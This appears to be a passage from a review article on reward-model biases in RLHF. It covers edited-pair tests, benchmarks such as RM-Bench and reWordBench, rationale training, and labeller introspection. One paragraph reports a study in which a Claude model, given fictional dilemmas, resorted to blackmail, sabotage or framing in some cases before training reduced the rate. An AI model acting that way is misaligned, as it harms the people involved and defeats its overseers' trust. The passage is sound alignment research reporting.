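Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice served as the human label. The judges for four attributes were online workers in the United States and the United Kingdom. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required expertise, although they had already decided that preferring vague answers to such questions was a flaw.

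For pair $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be the amplified version's score minus the other version's, and let $h_i$ be 1 if most people chose the amplified version and 0 otherwise. The two measures are

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\Delta_i > 0], \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,\mathbf{1}[\Delta_i > 0] - h_i\,\big|$$

Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the amplified version, and miscalibration is the share in which it disagrees with the human majority. Both depend on which response the model scores higher in each pair, whereas RATE's proof concerns average score differences, and unintended changes that cancel out in an average can still determine which response scores higher in a given pair.

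The researchers tested four reward models built from Llama and Gemma, all trained on preference pairs from the Skywork collection. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average. They chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the answer with more jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9% for people.

For jargon and vagueness, reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than 50% of pairs. If the two had chosen independently at the rates given for jargon, they would have disagreed in about 49% of pairs, so the reward models' choices did not help predict which jargon-heavy answers people liked. Structure had the lowest disagreement, at 12.6%, largely because both people and reward models nearly always chose the structured answer.

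Some of the disagreement comes from the human labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues report agreement among three judges, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. Judges choosing at random between the two answers would score 75%, though the option to vote for a tie would lower that figure. Even an excellent reward model would therefore often disagree with the majority choice on these two attributes.

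Across the five attributes, the average correlation between having more of the attribute and winning was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. The researchers looked for the source of this difference in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one response was structured, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. But people chose the jargon-heavy version in 20.9% of the edited pairs. This comparison is loose because the questions and judges were different, but it fits the problem with ordinary responses. An ordinary answer with technical terms may also contain expertise that labellers value, while rewriting a plain answer in technical terms adds no expertise.

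Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges of the same pairs. These language models chose the sycophantic answer in about 75% to 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people.

### Repairing the reward models

The researchers then tried to correct the reward models with counterfactual data. They took training pairs in which neither response had the unwanted attribute, added it to the rejected response, and kept the original chosen response as the preferred one. They fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each attribute. For the structure and jargon attributes, they also included some ordinary examples.

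Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The average gap between the reward models' skew and people's skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The table lists the change for each attribute in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Attribute | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
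| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

Miscalibration clearly fell only for jargon and vagueness. For length, the reward models chose longer answers less often, but their choices matched people's hardly more than before. This may be because the version with the attribute always loses in the new pairs. A reward model can learn from them to score long answers lower, but not which long answers people like. For structure and sycophancy, the models' original skew was already equal to or below people's, so lowering it further overcorrected.

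The new pairs are also far from minimal. The chosen response was already better than the rejected one before GPT-4o added jargon to the rejected one, so a reward model that ignores jargon can still fit the label. Pairing the rejected response with its jargon-heavy version would have isolated jargon, but to label that pair, the researchers would have needed to know that people prefer the plain version.

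### Every token as an answer

Rewriting a paragraph always risks changing more than intended. If an answer is a single token, a researcher can replace it with every other token in the vocabulary without the help of a language model. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* applies this method to ten reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, using the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama 3 vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so the scores from one reward model that uses it cover about 8 billion one-token pairs.

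The results differed even between two reward models from the same developer. The one built from Gemma gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope", while the one built from Llama scored "freedom" highest and also favoured "opportunity" and "discovery". The Gemma model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for groups of people, such as "homosexuals". The researchers suspect that such words appear more often in rejected training responses, but they didn't test this.

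Capital letters affected the scores too. The Llama model gave "LOVE" 3.25 points, "Love" 2.67 and "love" 2.28, compared with 3.36 for "freedom". Most of the gap between "freedom" and "love" disappears when "love" is in capitals. Comparing only the lowercase words would have suggested a strong preference for one value over the other, when much of the difference came from capitalization.

Changing the prompt helps show whether a reward model scores a word highly in general or because it answers the question. When the researchers asked for the "best" thing, the scores were close to those for the "greatest". When they asked for the "worst", negative words scored higher, as they should. But the ranking did not simply reverse, since many tokens scored badly on both the positive and negative questions, and a few, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. In most of the models, scores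 also differed more among positive words than among negative ones when the question was positive.

The experiment also provides evidence about familiarity, one of the four possible reasons for choosing "100 °C". Frequent English words tended to score higher. After the researchers adjusted for how positive each word is, the association remained in two of the ten models for the "best" question, five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". Frequent words differ from rare ones in many other ways, so this evidence has the same weakness as the naive method.

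The researchers compared the scores with human preferences from a website where more than 12,000 people had made 1.8 million choices between things, people and ideas from Wikipedia. The average rank correlation was 0.29 between a reward model and people, and 0.55 between two reward models. This means that a reward model and the human ranking agreed on the order of roughly 64% of pairs, and two reward models agreed on roughly 78%. People ranked "Universe" first, while the reward models ranked it 320th on average. The website's visitors saw pictures and were asked which item they ranked higher, so the different question may explain part of the gap.

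### Preferences from the base model

Scoring every token shows that the Llama and Gemma reward models differ, but not why. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated the source of the difference in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using 54 versions of the prompt and word lists from psychology. Reward models built from Llama ranked words for personal achievement, such as "success", relatively high, while those built from Gemma favoured words for relationships, such as "friends". The pattern reversed on prompts about the worst thing.

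The language models already differed in the same way before reward-model training. Llama gave relatively high probabilities to achievement words as answers, and Gemma to relationship words.

Christian and colleagues then trained reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model on the same 77,000 preference pairs with the same settings. The difference between them shrank at first but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. In further runs with other data, it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to reduce the difference substantially, and reward models built from a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that much training.

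The labels were the same in each comparison, so they cannot explain why one reward model favours "freedom" and another "love". One would expect this difference if the preference data contain little information about how to rank such words, so that the ranking depends largely on the base model.

### Edits that should not change the ranking

Another way to test a fixed reward model is to make changes that should not affect which response wins. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 such changes to RewardBench examples. Srivastava and colleagues later tested Crome on a rebuilt version of reWordBench. The original study tested ten leading models from December 2024. The table gives the accuracy of one of them, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, before and after some of the changes.

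| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one random word from the prompt and from each response | 91% | 89% |
| Paraphrase the prompt and responses | 91% | 75% |
| Exchange the answer formats of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions | 95% | 73% |
| Add the comment "bad" to every line of both programs | 93% | 93% |
| Add "bad" to every line of the correct program and "good" to the incorrect one | 93% | 22% |
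| Append each program to the end of the other | 93% | 15% |

Deleting a word had little effect on the accuracy of any of the ten models, with changes ranging from a 1-point gain to a 4-point loss. Single words may still be important to the models' scores, because a randomly chosen word seldom decides which answer is correct, and the researchers discarded deletions that changed the text too much by an automatic measure of similarity.

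The comments are more informative because they don't affect how a program runs. When both programs had the same comment, its effect on the two scores cancelled out and accuracy stayed at 93%. With opposite comments, the reward model usually chose the faulty program. All ten models lost at least 35 points on this test, so a one-word comment on each line influenced their choices more than whether the code worked.

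In RewardBench's mathematical examples, every correct solution puts the final answer in a box, and every incorrect one puts it under the heading "Answer", so a reward model can score well by rewarding the box. Exchanging the two formats lowered the model's score from 95% to 73%, which suggests that the format contributed to the original score. The model still chose the correct solution in most pairs, so it must also have used something besides the format.

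Wu and colleagues tried to make a reward model more stable by penalising differences between its scores for a response and for a paraphrase $\tilde y$ of it. With $s$ as the target score from the training data, the loss for each response was

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

The second term is zero when the two versions have equal scores, so it works like a neutral pair. With $\alpha = 10$, the accuracy lost by altering Chat-Hard examples fell from 16.6 to 8.7 points. About half of this improvement came from accuracy on the unaltered examples falling from 70.6% to 66.4%, and the rest came from accuracy on the altered examples rising from 54.1% to 57.7%. The method also reduced accuracy losses from changes unlike paraphrasing, but accuracy on altered safety examples was slightly lower than with ordinary training.

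### Subtle errors and attractive style

A reward model could be perfectly stable under harmless changes and still miss a change that matters. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models detect errors. It illustrates the problem with three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead until someone looks. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored each description.

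| Description | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct: the cat illustrates quantum superposition | 4.48 |
| Wrong: "superposition" replaced by "entanglement" | 4.47 |
| Wrong, with a further clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics | 4.66 |

Replacing the one word that makes the description correct lowered the score by 0.01, and adding an uninformative clause raised it by 0.19. The one-word replacement produces a minimal pair, but most of the benchmark's pairs differ by more than that. For general chat, GPT-4o inserted factual errors into its own correct answers. For mathematics and code, the researchers chose one correct and one incorrect answer from several independent attempts by GPT-4o, so the two can differ throughout.

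GPT-4o then wrote each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives three easy comparisons, in which the correct answer is more elaborate; three normal ones, in which the styles match; and three hard ones, in which the incorrect answer is more elaborate. The next table shows the percentage accuracy of some reward models tested since 2024. The figures for the Skywork V2 models come from *Patterning in Practice* (2026).

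| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Skywork V2, small (Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters) | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 74.4 |
| Skywork V2, larger (Qwen3, 8 billion parameters) | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 |

In 2024, the reward model with the best average did worse than guessing on the hard comparisons. Newer models do much better. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports an average of 92.8% for a Skywork V2 model built from Llama-3.1-8B. To reach that average, the model would need about 78% on the hard comparisons even if it made no mistakes on the easy and normal ones.

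The hard score should not be read alone. SOLAR did well on the hard comparisons but scored only 57.5% on the easy ones, as one would expect from a model that gives elaborate answers lower scores. *Patterning in Practice* reports a milder case of the same trade-off. Its debiasing method raised a reward model's hard accuracy from 42.4% to 52.6% but lowered its easy accuracy from 87.6% to 82.0%.

Style still misleads some fast automatic judges. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) tested JEV, a commercial system that returns a verdict and its probability without written reasoning. JEV came within about two points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chat quality and safety, but was 13.5 points behind on RM-Bench pairs in which the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. Its stated confidence also predicted its errors less well on these pairs than on pairs with matching styles.

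Liu and colleagues also compared explicit and implicit reward models trained on the same four datasets. The implicit models scored 2 to 5 points higher on average. In the paraphrase experiment by Razin and colleagues, however, implicit models' preference rankings reversed when the wording changed. It therefore depends on the edits in the test which form appears more reliable.

Even a perfect score on RM-Bench would not show whether a reward model prefers correct answers or familiar ones. For example, "superposition" is the correct word for Schrödinger's cat and probably also the word that appears with it most often in print. Telling the two preferences apart would require questions with a familiar wrong answer, such as Sydney for the capital of Australia.

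### One score difference, several histories

Suppose a reward model scores "freedom" one point above "love". Labellers may have preferred answers about freedom, the base model may already have favoured the word, or "love" may have appeared in rejected answers that were bad for other reasons. Replacing one word with the other gives the same one-point difference in all three cases. Christian and colleagues could trace part of such a difference to the base model only because they trained new reward models and controlled the data.

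The difference may also change with the surrounding text. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured the effect of jargon in answers to 100 short English questions, and the same reward models may score jargon differently in a long conversation between engineers.

Suppose edits to many answers show that a reward model scores familiar numbers higher, whether or not they are correct. The labellers may have chosen familiar numbers because they did not know the right ones, and the reward model learned to do the same. Or the labellers may have known the right answers, but the correct numbers in the training data were also the familiar ones, so the reward model learned to favour familiarity. The reward model's scores are the same in both cases, but the developer needs better-informed labellers in the first and different questions in the second.

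## What labellers' reasons and further questions add

A developer who finds that a reward model favours familiar numbers could ask the labellers why they chose "100 °C". Labellers could state a reason, say which features matter to them, or rate how strongly they prefer their choice. They could also judge another pair, chosen to distinguish between the remaining explanations. How useful these answers are depends partly on how reliably people judge small differences.

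### Human judgements of nearly identical texts

The clearest measurements come from grammar. When Warstadt and colleagues tested their English minimal pairs on people, individual judges chose the intended sentence 88.6% of the time, and the majority chose it for 96.4% of the pairs. In *BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026), 260 native Romanian speakers chose the intended sentence in 96% of trials on grammatical contrasts. Two speakers who judged the same pair agreed 93.1% of the time. The Romanian sentences had a median length of six words, so a change was hard to overlook.

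Even in this favourable setting, some edits don't work as their designers intended. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, re-examined 348 of the English pairs, each with about 20 judges. For 19 pairs (5.5%), at most half the judges chose the intended sentence. For example, the judges split evenly between "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from". In Quebec French, the share was 6.6% of 1,693 pairs.

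Language models were poor at finding these failures. Three models choosing between the English sentences matched the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But each model caught at most 20% of the pairs whose label people had rejected, while a single human judge caught 47%. A developer who used language models to check edited pairs would therefore miss most of the edits whose labels people reject.

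Comparable figures for chatbot answers are scarcer and come from pairs with larger differences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to each of several questions they had once asked a chatbot. One of the two answers drew on stored facts about them. Of 821 judgements, 148 (18%) were ties. Ten people repeated 75 judgements three days later and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called an answer "much" better (34 of 46) than "slightly" better (17 of 29), though the samples are small.

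The number of ties also depends on how annotators are asked to judge the pair. In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024), annotators who compared two messages directly called 8.5% of pairs equal. When they scored each message separately, 19.5% of pairs had equal scores.

In *ReFigBench* (2026), which concerns reconstructed scientific figures, an automated judge agreed with people more often when its two quality scores were further apart. It matched people's choices about half the time when the scores were within two points of each other, and 87.0% of the time when they were more than ten points apart.

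A one-token edit can make a large difference in quality, so labellers who notice that "100 °C" has become "90 °C" and know the correct temperature should nearly all prefer the same response. Highlighting the changed number would make them less likely to miss it, but they would then give it more attention than an ordinary reader would.

### Reasons attached to preferences

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, added a written explanation to each preference pair. Their method, rationale-DPO, trains a language model both to prefer the chosen response and to produce the explanation $e$. With $r_{\text{IM}}$ as the implicit reward, the loss for each pair is

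$$-\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{IM}}(x,y_c) - r_{\text{IM}}(x,y_r)\big) \;-\; \gamma \log \pi(e \mid x,\, y_c \succ y_r)$$

where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the explanation. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on up to 12,000 pairs and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of the model before preference training. On one dataset, ordinary DPO levelled off at a win rate of about 60% after 9,000 pairs. Rationale-DPO reached that rate with 3,000 pairs and later exceeded 66%. Its answers were also less than a fifth as long on average.

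Models did much worse when trained on explanations that didn't fit the pairs. A model trained on explanations shuffled between pairs won less than 1% of comparisons against a model trained on the originals, and one trained on explanations with reversed meanings won 10%. Shuffling also teaches a model to write irrelevant text, which may partly explain the lower win rate.

A language model, not the labellers, wrote the explanations after learning which response had won, so it would probably justify "100 °C" as correct whatever the labeller had been thinking. The explanations contain no new evidence about the labeller, but they can still help because they supply the background knowledge that lets a human reader dismiss digit counting as a reason.

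Just and colleagues support their method with a bound on the error in predicting preferences. The bound is tightest when the label almost determines the explanation, and it counts any further content as irrelevant. But if an explanation records which of four equally likely reasons applied, it contains two bits that the label doesn't determine. The bound therefore loosens when explanations distinguish between reasons, and it cannot show that they help a model learn the right one.

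A labeller's stated reason can separate features that always change together, so one pair could in principle be enough to determine the weights in the boiling-water example. The label gives $w_1 + w_2 + w_3 + w_4 = 2$ for the weights on correctness, size, digit count and familiarity. If the labeller writes that only correctness mattered, and this is true, the other three weights are zero and $w_1 = 2$.

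An honest labeller who picks 100 because it looks familiar may well believe that it is correct, and will say so. As evidence about why the labeller chose 100, the stated reason is therefore better at ruling out size and digit count than familiarity. The training method also has to connect the reason to the score. With the loss above, a model could learn to write "because it is correct" while its implicit reward still favoured larger numbers.

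Explanations have also helped in a different kind of training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested one of Anthropic's Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone. Training on similar dilemmas in which the model behaved well reduced misconduct on the test only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3%, and with more data to about 1%. But training on test-like cases did not reduce misconduct in separate audits. A much smaller dataset, in which the model advised users on their own dilemmas according to written principles, worked as well on the test and better in the audits. The study mostly used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses, and did not examine reward models. The datasets also differed in ways other than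 the reasons they included, so the results don't isolate the effect of explanations.

### Asking which features matter

A free-text reason may be vague, so a developer can instead ask about particular features. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, did this with pictures of mushrooms that varied in six features, such as colour, smell and weight. People chose the better of two mushrooms, said which they preferred on each feature, and described the features that mattered to their choice. The method treats any feature they didn't mention as irrelevant, and creates new pairs by swapping those features between the two mushrooms and keeping the original label.

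Applied to the boiling-water example, the method would create a pair in which the correct answer is the smaller number and nothing else has changed. If the preference is equally strong in both pairs, the equations are

$$w_1 + w_2 + w_3 + w_4 = 2, \qquad w_1 - w_2 + w_3 + w_4 = 2$$

and subtracting one from the other gives $w_2 = 0$. Exchanging digit count and familiarity in the same way removes $w_3$ and $w_4$. The labeller has answered one extra question, and the developer has three extra equations.

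These new pairs are easy to make when a mushroom is a list of six values. With text they may be impossible. For example, no two-digit Celsius temperature is the correct boiling point of water at sea level. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that text features such as toxicity may be hard to exchange. The developer also has to think of the features before asking about them, and a labeller who doesn't mention familiarity may not have considered it.

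In the user study, 36 people, 12 for each of three question types, answered 30 questions each. Reward models trained on comparisons plus feature preferences and descriptions became accurate with fewer examples than those trained on comparisons alone. The advantage was largest when few features affected the reward. People who gave descriptions did not report significantly more difficulty than those who only compared mushrooms, but with 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

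The researchers gave participants the reward function and trained them to calculate each mushroom's score. The study therefore shows that people can communicate reasons they have been given, which is easier than identifying the reasons behind their own preferences.

### Strength of preference

Strength asks less of labellers, who only have to say how much better one response is. A developer can also estimate it from how many labellers agree or how quickly they decide. *ResponseRank* is a training method for such signals. Because one person's "slightly better" may be another's "much better", it can rank comparisons separately for each annotator, and it uses only their order. For two comparisons with score differences $s_1$ and $s_2$, where the preference in the first is stronger, training increases

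$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + 1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2} + 1}$$

The 1 represents an imaginary comparison that has no score difference and always ranks last. It pushes $s_1$ and $s_2$ above zero, so the chosen responses score higher than the rejected ones. With only one comparison, the expression reduces to the Bradley-Terry probability.

The researchers tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset with four human judgements of each pair of chatbot answers. Using agreement among the four annotators to measure preference strength improved accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training, and matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. Annotators' own ratings of preference strength added only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.414). Response times did poorly. The annotators had also answered other questions about each pair,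 which may have obscured how long the choice itself took.

In the boiling-water example, strength can replace the information that otherwise comes from disagreement. Suppose labellers always choose the correct answer to the three number questions. Their choices alone leave room for some weight on size. If they also feel equally strongly about all three, then

$$w_1 + w_2 + w_3 \;=\; w_1 - w_2 \;=\; w_1 - w_2 - w_3$$

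and both $w_2$ and $w_3$ must be zero. *ResponseRank* uses only the order of strengths and avoids ties, so it would have to approach this result through inequalities.

Adding familiarity changes all three expressions by the same amount, $w_4$, because the familiar answer is also the correct one each time. Equal strengths therefore don't show how much of the preference comes from correctness and how much from familiarity, and a very strong preference shows only that their sum is large.

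### Choosing the next comparison

To separate two features that have always changed together, a developer can look for a comparison on which they conflict. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, automate part of this search with a method called IMPEC. It keeps a probability distribution over possible reward models and estimates how much each new item would reduce the uncertainty:

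$$\text{information gain} = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(\theta \mid \text{answer})\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the reward model's parameters and $H$ for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. IMPEC chooses the item with the highest expected gain and collects comparisons until it finds the item's place in a ranked list. It then derives the preference between that item and every other item on the list without further comparisons.

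Suppose correctness and familiarity are equally probable explanations for the choice of "100 °C", and whichever is true has a weight of 2. Asking labellers to compare 100 °C with 80 °C at sea level has an information gain of zero, since both explanations predict the same answers. Asking them to choose between Canberra and Sydney as the capital of Australia has a gain of 0.47 bits, out of the 1 bit needed to determine which explanation is true. One vote for Canberra raises the probability of correctness from 50% to 88%, and a second independent vote raises it to 98%.

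Chen and colleagues tested IMPEC on Confusing Minigrid, six simple grid worlds with built-in spurious features. In three of them, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops, so a reward model may learn to reward still water, which the agent can get by stopping anywhere. The table gives the average true reward earned by agents trained on the learned reward models, over five runs with different random seeds. The p-values are from tests of whether IMPEC did better than ordinary training.

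| Task | Ordinary comparisons | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 12.90 | 18.13 | 0.10 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 7.17 | 11.78 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.70 | 17.65 | 0.08 |
| Lava-Position | 3.51 | 7.21 | 0.01 |
| Fetch | 10.60 | 11.52 | 0.26 |
| Go To Door | 1.58 | 1.67 | 0.37 |

IMPEC had the higher average on every task, but only the Lava-Position difference was statistically significant at the 0.05 level. In a larger test with 25 runs per method, agents failed in 2 runs with IMPEC and 6 with ordinary training, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.082). Choosing informative pairs without building the ranked list also led to 6 failures, so selection alone doesn't explain the improvement.

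IMPEC chooses from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour, so if the collection has no question with a familiar wrong answer, somebody has to write one. IMPEC also measures uncertainty only among the reward functions its network can represent.

### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Psychologists have long doubted that people know why they make the choices they do. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned its position, and they described differences in quality that didn't exist.

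Wu tested whether the problem extends to preference labelling. Fifty annotators each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses and then explained some of their choices. On four trials each, the explanation page secretly presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. The annotators did not report the swap in 91% of these 200 trials. One annotator had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other response, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, the annotator praised it as specific and accurate.

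An annotator who doesn't notice the swap may still have had a real reason for the original choice. In 34.5% of the trials, the explanation matched the response the annotator had originally chosen, which suggests some memory of the choice. In another 35.5%, it was too vague to match either response. It drew on the substituted response in only 21%, and these are the clearest cases of reasons that could not have produced the choice. Annotators also saw only one response when they explained their choice, whereas a developer can ask for the reason while both are visible.

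*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found that people can know the reasons for their choices quite well. Participants made 100 choices between rental homes or between films that varied on nine labelled attributes, then reported how much each attribute had mattered. The researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Other people who saw the same choices and were paid for accuracy guessed the weights less well, so participants were probably not just inferring their reasons from what they had chosen.

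These conditions favour accurate reports, because the attributes had names and varied separately over many choices. That variation also let the researchers check the reports, since 100 varied choices were enough to estimate the weights without them. A choice on a single minimal pair doesn't determine the weights, so a developer most needs the stated reason when it is hardest to check.

A developer can still test a stated reason by asking the same labeller further questions. Someone who says they chose "100 °C" because it was correct should also choose Canberra over Sydney as the capital of Australia. If they choose Sydney, the developer can ask them separately what the capital is. Answering "Sydney" would suggest that they had the fact wrong, while answering "Canberra" would suggest that they chose carelessly or preferred something other than correctness.
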